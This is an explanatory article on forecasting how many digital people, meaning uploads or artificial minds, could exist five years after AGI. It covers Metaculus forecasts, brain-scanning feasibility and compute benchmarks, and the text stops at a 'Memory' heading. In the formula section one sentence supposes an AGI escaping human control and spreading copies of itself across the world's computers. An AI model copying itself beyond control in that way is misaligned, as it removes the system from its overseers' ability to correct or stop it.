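# Forecasting how many digital people could exist in the years after artificial general intelligence

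## What is being forecast

In July 2024 Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts future events, opened a question titled *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people, what will be their population?* Digital people are persons who run on computers. Some might be uploads, working models of particular human brains built from scans. Others might be artificial minds of comparable standing that never had a biological original. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Digital people remain hypothetical, so any answer rests on assumptions about neuroscience, computer hardware, consumer demand and law, and disagreements about each compound. The answer scale runs to 10¹⁶ people, more than a million times the number of humans now alive, but the median forecast was about 375,000.

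The forecast is conditional on two assumptions. The question belongs to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions in which forecasters assume, unless a question states otherwise, that AGI has not caused human extinction. Here they also assume that digital people exist, so someone who thinks digital people very unlikely may still forecast a billion of them. A separate question, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024), covers the likelihood of uploads. Another Metaculus question concerns world GDP per capita for "biological plus digital humans", which makes sense only if one can add the two populations together.

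The date of the count depends on the date of AGI, and forecasting questions use different tests for AGI. At one point in 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one. Five years after the later date is November 2035, less than two months before the population question closes. Chip makers will keep adding hardware during the roughly three years between the two dates, so a forecaster who has the weaker system in mind should expect fewer computers at the time of the count.

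### Karnofsky's account of digital people

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a computer simulation of a specific person in a virtual environment, who reacts to virtual hunger, virtual weather and a virtual inbox just as the original would. His central case is uploads, and he draws much of his inspiration from *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about an economy of uploads. Because digital people are software, anyone with access to the file can copy them exactly, and they can run faster than humans (Karnofsky suggests perhaps thousands or millions of times faster) or more slowly to save money.

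Copying is the more important of the two for forecasting. A human population takes decades to double, but a digital population can grow as fast as hardware becomes available. In a companion piece, Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky describes a scenario in which a few tens of thousands of people have their brains scanned, the resulting digital people copy themselves and have digital children, and they eventually far outnumber biological humans. The number of people who volunteer for a scan therefore does not limit the size of the digital population.

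Karnofsky counts minds that were never human as digital people. His main article includes entities unlike us that we could still properly regard as "descendants" of humanity. According to the Cold Takes FAQ, an upload is only one form of digital person, and most of the argument applies to any digital entity that has moral value and human rights, as non-digital people do, and can interact with its environment with at least the skill and ingenuity of today's people. Designers who understood both properties well enough could build such an entity without imitating a brain. Karnofsky thinks it reasonably likely that digital people will be quite different from today's humans by the time they are possible, or soon afterwards.

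This breadth greatly affects the forecast. An AGI system passes the test of skill almost by definition, so whether its copies are digital people depends almost entirely on whether they have moral value. If they do, the digital population includes every running copy of the AGI and may be large from the first day. If they do not, the population five years later depends on uploading or another kind of artificial mind, and may well be zero. The title of the Metaculus question fits either reading.

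Karnofsky's case for the moral value of digital people rests on consciousness. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in a brain with an electronic device that responds to the same signals in the same way. The person behaves exactly as before. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one at a time. The person never remarks that experience is growing dim, because the set-up rules out any change in behaviour. At the end, the whole network could sit outside the head and run on simulated inputs, and Karnofsky concludes that it would be as conscious as the original. A critic can reply that the set-up guarantees only the same behaviour, and that experience might need living tissue. The argument also supports consciousness in a copy of a brain far better than in an AI system with a different internal organisation, which shares none of the structure that the replacements preserve.

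Karnofsky allows that a system might pass one of the two tests and fail the other. There could be very capable AIs without moral value, alongside digital beings that have experiences but few skills. He suggests that one could then think of a "digital person" as a team of both, but there is no obvious way to count such teams.

A smaller dispute is whether moral standing belongs in the definition. EA Forum's *Digital person*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines the term as a person running on digital computing hardware, and attributes to Karnofsky the view that such people would have the same moral standing as humans. According to a note on the entry, he defines them as people who are digital, not as moral patients (beings whose interests count morally), and argues for their standing separately. If moral standing is part of the definition, doubt about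 machine consciousness lowers the expected number of digital people; otherwise the doubt leaves the number unchanged and concerns only how much they matter.

### The basic formula

A Metaculus staff member, announcing the series in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, advised readers to examine how forecasters reason about certain long-term questions before giving the predictions much weight. For digital people, the simplest way to do this is to break the number into parts.

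Engineers measure the speed of a computer in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Let the hardware stock be the total FLOP/s of all AI chips in service at a given date. The allocation share is the fraction of that stock that runs digital people. The compute benchmark is the FLOP/s that one digital person needs in order to run at human speed. Then:

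**population = hardware stock × allocation share ÷ compute benchmark**

If the hardware stock is 10²³ FLOP/s and the allocation share is 1%, both round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, then 10²¹ FLOP/s is available for digital people. The Cold Takes FAQ cites 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as one report's best guess for reproducing what a human brain does. Dividing 10²¹ by that benchmark gives one million digital people. With the same report's high-end figure of 10²² FLOP/s, the same hardware supports one person at a tenth of human speed.

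The million is a conditional forecast, the kind Metaculus requests. It assumes that digital people are feasible and that law and society permit them. Multiplying it by the probability of those conditions gives the expected number, which is 100,000 if the probability is 10%. That number averages a 90% chance of no digital people with a 10% chance of a million, so it doesn't describe either outcome. The median forecast without the condition would be zero. The expected number may be reasonable for deciding how much preparation is worthwhile, but someone designing institutions for a world that already has digital people needs the million.

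Forecasters are usually unsure of the conditional population, so multiplying its median by a probability understates the expected number, often badly. Suppose a forecaster thinks a thousand and a billion are equally likely. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is one million, but the average is about 500 million, because the billion accounts for nearly all of it.

To estimate how many AGIs could work at once, BlueDot Impact's *Counting AGIs* uses the same method, dividing the available computing power by the amount each AGI needs. The result is a count of digital people only if each AGI qualifies as a person. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong noted that the calculation assumes the AGIs run on the computers that trained them, and the same point applies to the calculation for digital people. If the software leaked onto the internet, or if an AGI escaped human control and spread copies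 of itself, the relevant stock would be most of the world's computing power, so a forecast should state which stock it uses.

The number of digital people also depends on how fast they run. At a fixed benchmark, the hardware that runs a million people at human speed could instead run about a thousand people at a thousand times human speed. The total amount of thinking per day is the same in both cases.

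### Capacity, population and cumulative total

"The number of digital people" can mean three things in a forecast: how many the hardware could run, how many it will be running on a given date, or how many will ever have existed.

Capacity is the formula with an allocation share of 100%. In the worked example it is 100 million, a hundred times the population. Reporting capacity as population therefore assumes that every AI chip in the world runs only digital people. How much of the capacity is used depends on what people, or whoever else controls the computers, choose to do. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argues that being able to produce vast numbers of digital minds does not mean we will choose to. If people build digital minds to serve existing human needs, he expects large numbers only where smaller numbers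 cannot easily meet those needs, or where extra minds become so cheap that nobody cares about the cost. He doubts that computing power will be the main constraint.

The cumulative total can exceed the population by just as much. Karnofsky imagines temporary copies that finish a task and then retire, running slowly at low cost. If the owners instead deleted each copy after a week and started a new one, the million places in the example would host about 52 million digital people in a year, with never more than a million at once. An ethicist who cares about lives begun and ended might want the cumulative total, but the Metaculus question concerns the population at one date.

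Forecasts of how many humans will be uploaded in a given period are also not comparable with forecasts of how many digital people will exist, though the two can be confused. In 2019 Metaculus opened a question on the maximum number of humans who will undergo uploading in any five-year period, if someone successfully emulates a whole human brain by 2100. The question counts only the humans who are uploaded. If a woman is uploaded once and her upload then makes 999 copies of itself, she adds one to that count and a thousand to the digital population.

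### Two studies and two definitions

Shiller's report and an expert survey provide much of the available evidence on scale. Both use the term "digital minds", which is broader than "digital people", but they define it differently.

Shiller defines digital minds by observable traits and leaves open whether the systems have experiences. He estimates their number from demand by predicting how many people will adopt each possible use, such as virtual friends, therapists and robot workers. He also estimates it from hardware by projecting the supply of AI chips and assuming that a small share of it, 0.01% or 0.1% in his main scenarios, runs digital minds.

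For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, including brain simulations. They told participants to consider only digital minds whose welfare capacity (the amount of good or harm that can befall them) is at least roughly as high as a typical human's. They warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

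Shiller lists five traits: goals that stay consistent over time, a stable personality, the ability to navigate an environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these traits, but not all, to qualify. An unintelligent program would qualify if it had a coherent personality and could learn from interacting with the world, while a system that gives intelligent answers but has no stable goals, perception or personality would not qualify strongly.

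The definitions disagree about a virtual friend that remembers its user, keeps the same character from month to month and feels nothing. Shiller would count it as a digital mind, and he expects consumer products of this general kind to make up most of the digital minds in his median case. Caviola and Saad would not count it, and it would meet Karnofsky's test of moral value only if something other than experience can confer such value. A conscious program with the welfare capacity of a mouse might have enough of Shiller's traits to qualify, but it falls below the threshold in Caviola and Saad's survey. A conscious upload of a human being meets all of these definitions. Forecasts for uploads alone should therefore be much lower than the others, and Shiller's headline figure of hundreds of millions of digital minds by 2050 is not evidence that anyone will have uploaded a brain by then.

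The studies also differ in what they add up. Shiller mostly counts individuals by the role they play for users, so one model on one cluster of chips that converses as a hundred different virtual friends counts as a hundred individuals. Caviola and Saad looked for a rule for telling digital minds apart but found none that suited them. They left the matter open, partly because they thought most answers would not depend on it. For growth, they asked how long after the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. A single being with a thousand times the human capacity would meet the lowest threshold on its own.

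The forecasts also measure time differently. Shiller gives figures for calendar years up to 2050, while Metaculus counts from AGI. The survey's growth question counts from the creation of the first digital mind, which participants were to assume is a machine-learning system created by 2040. If AGI arrives in 2030 and the first digital mind in 2034, the Metaculus count in 2035 comes only one year into the growth that the surveyed experts describe.

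## Whether human brains could be uploaded within a few years of AGI

Uploads are the least disputed kind of digital person, so a forecaster needs to judge whether anyone could make one within five years of AGI. Making one takes five steps: preserving a brain and imaging it in fine detail, using software to reconstruct the wiring from the images, inferring how each cell and synapse behaves, running the resulting model on computers, and checking that the model is the same mind as the original. As of late 2026, nobody has completed all five for any animal, even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and a wiring diagram that dates from 1986.

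### Scanning a brain and tracing its wiring

The first step, scanning the brain, destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image the slices with electron microscopes. They need this much detail because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide. A newer method, expansion microscopy, embeds the tissue in a gel that swells to many times its original size, so that light microscopes can resolve individual synapses. The method can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss.

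Tracing software then follows each fibre from one image to the next. A fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Even rare tracing errors can therefore split a neuron in two or merge it with its neighbour, and human proofreaders have to find and correct them.

Researchers have done all this for the fruit fly. The FlyWire project's 2024 map of an adult female brain has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and took 33 person-years of proofreading. In June 2026, *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, it shows how the brain connects to the rest of the body, which earlier maps left out.

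The best maps of mammal brains cover about a cubic millimetre. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a piece of mouse visual cortex that makes up about 0.2% of the animal's brain and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January of that year, proofreaders had corrected the tracing of only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. A similar piece of human cortex, which surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient, contains about 16,000 cells, and the first public release of its map included 104 proofread cells.

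Estimates of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put imaging at $200–300 million and proofreading at $7–21 billion, with up to 17 years of work. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks it could now be done in about five years for $100 million. His plan relies on expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron a distinct colour, and PATHFINDER, a proofreading tool from Google. PATHFINDER's developers reported an 84-fold gain in proofreading speed, though Zanichelli and colleagues note that the result still needs validation on other datasets. Nobody has yet combined the three methods on a whole mouse brain.

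### From a mouse brain to a human one

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the best electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, would need roughly four years of continuous work to image the 500 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, 2,400 times as large, so the same microscopes would take about 9,600 years to image one. To finish in five years, they would have to scan about 1,920 times as fast.

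| Method | Tissue per microscope per year | Microscope-years for one human brain | Microscopes needed to finish in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 6.25 mm³ | 192,000 | 38,400 |
| Expansion microscopy at its demonstrated rate | 1.35 mm³ | 890,000 | 178,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with much faster optics (hypothetical) | 75 mm³ | 16,000 | 3,200 |

The electron microscopes alone would cost between $19 billion and $384 billion, at $0.5–10 million each. The second row extrapolates from a 2025 experiment that imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. The third comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo, which notes that an existing light microscope collects data 56 times as fast, but at too coarse a resolution to trace all the wiring. If engineers could combine that speed with the finer method,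 3,200 instruments at today's prices of $175,000–250,000 would cost less than $1 billion, excluding staff, chemicals and any repeat passes to label more proteins. The memo relied heavily on an AI model for its calculations, but this one follows directly from published scanning rates. Its main weakness is that it assumes optics that do not yet exist.

Existing brain-imaging projects cover far less tissue than a whole human brain. One led by the Allen Institute, which specialises in brain mapping, aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years with two 91-beam microscopes. Imaging a human brain in the same time would mean covering 120,000 times as much tissue.

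Proofreading a whole brain by hand is not feasible. Experts spent over three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 150 million people. Storage looks more manageable. The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, a sizeable part of the world's 2025 storage capacity of about 16 zettabytes. But researchers have already compressed such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the total to roughly 20 exabytes, an amount that a few large data centres could hold.

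### Inferring how the cells behave, and running the model

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of how they affect each other. One team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

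Recording living neurons and fitting the model to the recordings would help, but nobody has recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once with enough precision to pick out single signals, even in a worm. The most recorded at once in a mouse is about a million neurons, somewhat more than 1% of the brain, and a single probe in a human patient picks up about a hundred. Light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage it, so Zanichelli and colleagues think a complete recording of a human brain will never be possible. They propose studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to scans of larger brains. It is unclear how well this would work in a mammal.

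Learning is harder still. Synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over hours and weeks, but the microscopes that can see them properly destroy the tissue, so nobody can use them to look at the same synapse twice. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls the rules for these changes the critical uncertainty. A model whose synapses couldn't change might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could never form a new memory, and many people would hesitate to call it a person. With slightly wrong rules, a model might think coherently while its moods and habits drifted away from the original's, as they can in someone who takes a drug for years. This would be bad for someone who hoped to survive by uploading, but it matters less to a population forecast because the upload would still be a person.

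The fourth step, running the model, has advanced faster than data collection. In 2024 a group at Berkeley published a model of the whole fly brain that reproduced the neural activity behind feeding and grooming. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was inactive and that the model did not fly, socialise or learn. Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual connections. Faster chips would speed up the simulation but would not make it a closer match to that person's brain. There is a separate dispute about how many FLOP/s a faithful model would need.

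### Checking that it is the same mind

In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, appeared to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The company had connected a model of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body in a physics simulator, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a*. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly a work in progress and credited other groups with the wiring map and brain models. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reported that neuroscientists asked how the brain could control the body without a modelled spinal cord, and that some accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

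The objection became more concrete two weeks after Eon's announcement, when The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* covered a preprint in which a network based on a worm's wiring controlled a digital fly's body. If a model of the wrong animal's brain can do this, lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is right, because the training that links brain to body may account for most of the movement. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation research, responded to the episode by calling for agreed success criteria, since the field still has no standard test for emulating a fly, let alone a particular human being.

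A test for a human upload would have to cover more than conversation. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it could not. But the tester needs to know what happened to tell the difference, and nobody can ask the original person after a destructive scan. Researchers would have to record the volunteer's memories, habits and skills beforehand and hold some of those records back for the test.

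Passing it would not settle the philosophical question of whether the upload is the same person as the original. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, considers a scan that leaves the original unharmed, so that a biological Dave and a digital Dave both exist. It seems natural to call the digital one a copy, but then it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave. One reply is that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely, which after a destructive scan is the upload. Chalmers leans towards counting destructive uploading as survival, but says he would hesitate to undergo it.

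A population forecast doesn't need to settle whether the digital Dave is the original Dave, because if he is conscious, he counts as one digital person either way. The dispute mainly affects how many people would volunteer to be uploaded. Whether he is conscious matters much more, because if only living tissue can have experiences, the number of conscious uploads will stay at zero however good the scans become.

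### How much AGI would speed up the work

Without assuming help from AGI, Schons expects a human brain to run on a computer "likely in the next few decades", and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. The two estimates are not independent, since Schons and an Allen Institute scientist both worked on the 2025 report. The field is also tiny, with fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on brain emulation.

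AGI could change that quickly, because copies of a capable system could do the work of a vastly larger field, designing microscopes, planning experiments and fitting models around the clock. Proofreading now makes up most of the cost of electron-microscope maps, but it consists largely of recognising patterns in images, so it might become almost free. Money might also matter less, since a fast scan could cost a few billion dollars and companies already spend hundreds of billions on AI.

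The remaining work is physical, and much of it has to happen in sequence. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists several delays that intelligence alone would not remove. Preparing the tissue takes weeks, and neurons grown in a dish for experiments take months to mature. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that failed to label an important protein could not label and scan the same brain again. It would therefore want to emulate at least one mouse, and perhaps monkeys, before risking a human. The paper estimates that the work would take about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, and more realistically over a year.

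The author offers this as a reason to think that emulation will arrive too late to help with the transition to AGI. For a five-year forecast, however, it suggests that emulation could arrive in time, since even two years of physical work would fit within the period. But the estimate assumes help from superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which may come well after AGI. In October 2026, the median of 357 forecasters on Metaculus was 28 months from weak AGI to superintelligence, which would leave 32 of the 60 months. The upper end of the displayed range was 117 months, in which case the five years would end before the fast schedule could begin.

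The schedule looks most optimistic about validation. Testing whether an emulated mouse learns over six months as a real one does requires observing a real mouse for six months. If the first model fails and the repair needs new experiments, researchers have to repeat the process. Three or four such failures would take up most of the five years, and past work on worms and flies gives little reason to expect the first attempt to succeed.

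### What forecasters expect

Metaculus forecasters think uploading within five years of AGI is unlikely, but their estimate has risen. On will_aldred's question, it went from 1% in November 2025, with 76 forecasters, to 4.5% in October 2026, with 85. With so few people, a handful of revised forecasts could account for much of the change. In October 2026, 92 forecasters gave uploading before AGI a 0.5% chance. In October 2025, 434 forecasters gave a 1% chance on an older Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016).

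In October 2025, the median forecast from 173 forecasters for the first full emulation of a human brain was November 2073, with a displayed range from January 2042 to 2207. These dates fit the low probability, since five years after the Metaculus median for general AI is 2035, before the range begins.

A gap of four decades between AGI and emulation is harder to explain among people who also expect superintelligence to follow AGI fairly soon. Some may doubt that more intelligence would help much with the biology. Others may doubt that anyone will pay for emulation, because a company with AGI can get skilled digital labour without scanning a brain. The forecasts do not separate these reasons. One determined billionaire or government might be enough to bring uploads sooner if the obstacle is demand, but money will not help much if the obstacle is biology.

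### One scan, many copies

Scanning capacity limits how many different people can be uploaded but not how many copies of each can be run, so the two numbers need separate forecasts. Each new person requires another scan, although researchers probably have to do most of the work of finding the rules for how neurons behave only once. If the first good scan comes four years after AGI, there might still be only one person uploaded a year later, with as many copies as the available hardware allows.

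In October 2025, 52 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 74,900 for the largest number of original humans uploaded in any five-year period, assuming a whole brain emulation by 2100. The displayed range was 302 to 15.7 million. Even with the hypothetical faster optics in the table, scanning 74,900 brains would take about 1.2 billion microscope-years, or 240 million microscopes running for five years. The forecasters were presumably imagining a mature industry later in the century, with far better scanners. Their median is therefore a poor guide to the first years after AGI, when a handful of originals seems a more reasonable guess.

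If a digital population were copied from a handful of volunteers, every copy would begin with the memories and skills of one of them, along with any defects the scan had introduced. A fault that the mouse tests missed would affect the whole population at once, and the copies' owners might have to stop running all of them until someone found a repair.

### Which kind of digital mind comes first

The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed in early 2025 thought that the first digital minds would probably be machine-learning systems, although they rated brain simulations the kind of system most likely to be capable of subjective experience in principle. These views are consistent because a brain simulation copies the one kind of system that everyone agrees can have experiences, but nobody can yet build a faithful one. Companies already build machine-learning systems and improve them every few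 months, although whether such systems could have experiences is much more controversial.

89% of participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Caviola and Saad caution that this may partly reflect confidence that AGI is close and uncertainty about digital minds, rather than a belief that one must come before the other. If the experts are right that machine-learning systems will come before uploads, the 4.5% forecast for uploading is weak evidence about whether any digital people will exist five years after AGI, because such systems can be built without scanning a brain.

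## How much computing one digital person needs

Forecasters can estimate the computing a digital person needs either from how much calculation a human brain does or from how much computing it takes to run an AI model of roughly the right ability. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, found published brain estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. The same hardware may therefore run a billion digital people by one forecaster's estimate and only a thousand by another's.

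### Counting the brain's signals

Shiller takes his figure for the human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, from Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, set out to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, such as solving a complex programming problem within an hour or reviewing a scientific paper within a week.

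Carlsmith's main method is to count signals at synapses. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its axon. At each synapse, the spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by an amount called the synaptic weight. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spike a second on average, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second. In the simplest model, each event takes one FLOP, because the computer only has to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage.

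Many earlier estimates assumed that each neuron spikes about 100 times a second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for that. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who found that even 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings often suggest higher rates, perhaps because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

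How much computing each synaptic event requires is less certain. The channels at a synapse take some milliseconds to open and close, and one researcher allows 40 FLOP for that process alone. Synapses also release their chemicals partly at random. Carlsmith guesses that a computer could imitate this randomness with little computation, but Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist he interviewed, thinks it is an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways. Carlsmith's full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s allows up to 100 FLOP per event at the highest event rate, to cover such effects along with learning and determining whether each neuron fires.

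Carlsmith compares this range with the results of other methods. One starts with the retina, whose job engineers understand fairly well. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the rest of the brain may work quite differently, and because newer models of retinal cells imply higher numbers.

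Another method uses physics to set an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, approximately, at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or about 2 × 10²² in a version that Carlsmith cites. The true figure is probably far lower. A 1998 study that he cites estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy. If that holds across the brain, the limit falls to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ bits a second, close to the estimate from counting synapses. Carlsmith doesn't consider the energy argument conclusive, but he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

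The last method estimates the brain's computation from its communication. AI Impacts estimated how often signals pass between neurons and compared this with how fast a few computers pass data around a network. If brains had the same ratio of communication to calculation as those computers, they would perform between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no strong reason to expect the same ratio, because it depends on how engineers chose to build those computers. Carlsmith has not vetted the estimate.

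He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. He stresses that he is not a neuroscientist, that the field has no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. Neuroscientists may also be missing something important about how brains compute. Two researchers tested standard neuroscience methods on a simple microprocessor, where they could observe and alter everything, but the methods did not reveal how the chip processed information.

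The true minimum could also be lower than any of these figures. Studying the brain can show how much computing is enough to do what a brain does, but a well-designed AI system might do the same with less.

### Copying a particular brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates how much computing power it would take to simulate a human brain at different levels of biological detail. The last column below applies these estimates to the 10²¹ FLOP/s available for digital people in the earlier worked example.

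| What the simulation represents | FLOP/s for one brain | What 10²¹ FLOP/s could run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 million people |
| Individual neurons that fire spikes | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 people |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | One person at a tenth of human speed |
| Chemistry within each cell | 10²⁵ | One person at 1/10,000 of human speed |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | Nobody, in practice |

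In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, participants favoured a level between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Most were already interested in brain emulation, so the poll isn't a survey of neuroscientists. Carlsmith also suspects that the figure for spiking neurons is inconsistent with its inputs. He reconstructs these as 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

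Much of the gap between Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and these figures comes from a difference in purpose. He estimates the computing needed to match a brain's abilities, so a model may replace any biological process with a shortcut that produces equally good results. An upload has to preserve a particular person. Suppose a scientist's upload reviews papers as well as she did, but recommends the ones she would have rejected. It would pass Carlsmith's test but be a poor copy of her. He explicitly sets aside whether a system would be the same person as anyone, so his central estimate is a doubtful benchmark for uploads.

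Part of the gap, however, depends only on how the simulation is programmed. Updating every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike arrives, takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, while updating a synapse only when a spike arrives takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. At Carlsmith's firing rates, the second method needs 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer updates and still includes every spike. Current AI chips are poor at skipping idle connections, though some newer ones are designed to do it better.

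The first uploads would probably need more computing than later ones, because researchers wouldn't yet know which biological details matter and would include many that don't. Once they had a working emulation, they could remove details one at a time and check whether its behaviour changed, so the computing needed per upload might fall quickly. Present simulations are still far from the theoretical figures. If the speed of the Fudan University simulation rose in proportion to the number of graphics chips, it would need between 0.9 million and 1.7 million chips to run at human speed, and it is much cruder than an upload would have to be.

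### The cost of running an AI model

If the first digital people are machine-learning systems, as the surveyed experts expect, it makes more sense to start with what such systems cost to run. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. It also has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, a computer multiplies each parameter it uses by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The benchmark is then:

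**FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second**

At 100 tokens a second, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. One with 405 billion needs 2 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 100 = 8.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for each token. A model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only 20 billion per token needs 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s at the same speed, a twentieth of what it would need if it used all of them.

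Shiller uses Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 405B, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024, as benchmarks because companies do not publish the details of their leading commercial models. He does not think either is much of a mind, since both lack agency and coherence over time. But he argues that these faults may come from how developers designed and trained the models, in which case a properly built system of the same size could be a mind.

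Shiller's table of benchmarks contains two figures that disagree with his own reasoning. It lists Llama-3 405B at 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but the 2-FLOP rule he cites gives about a tenth of that. It lists a mouse brain at 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, but his text gets 10¹² by dividing the human figure by 1,000, because a mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons. These errors do not affect his main hardware-based ranges, which rest on Llama-2 7B and the whole human brain. Shiller submitted the report in December 2025, and its public record shows no revised version.

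| System | Shiller's table (FLOP/s) | His stated method (FLOP/s) | People on 10²¹ FLOP/s, by stated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1 million |
| Parts of the human brain needed for a mind | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 10 to 100 million |
| Mouse brain | 7 × 10¹³ | 10¹² | 1 billion |
| Llama-3 405B | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 8.1 × 10¹³ | 12 million |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹² | 710 million |

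The second row leaves out brain tissue that mainly runs the body. Shiller points out that the cerebellum holds a large share of our neurons but contributes little to the mind, and that people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can live normal lives. The hemisphere example supports cutting the estimate by about half, so the rest of his tenfold reduction is largely a guess. This reduction also suits an artificial mind better than an upload, because an upload would presumably want to keep functions such as balance.

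The speed of 100 tokens a second is also a guess. Shiller treats one pass of the model over a 100-token sentence as a second of mental life. People speak at about three words, or four tokens, a second, and at that speed the larger Llama model would need only 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. But people also see, move and plan while they talk, and a model may need hundreds of tokens of written reasoning for a problem that a person solves at a glance. Nobody has a good way to convert tokens into seconds of human thought, so an estimate based on an AI model could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

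### Memory

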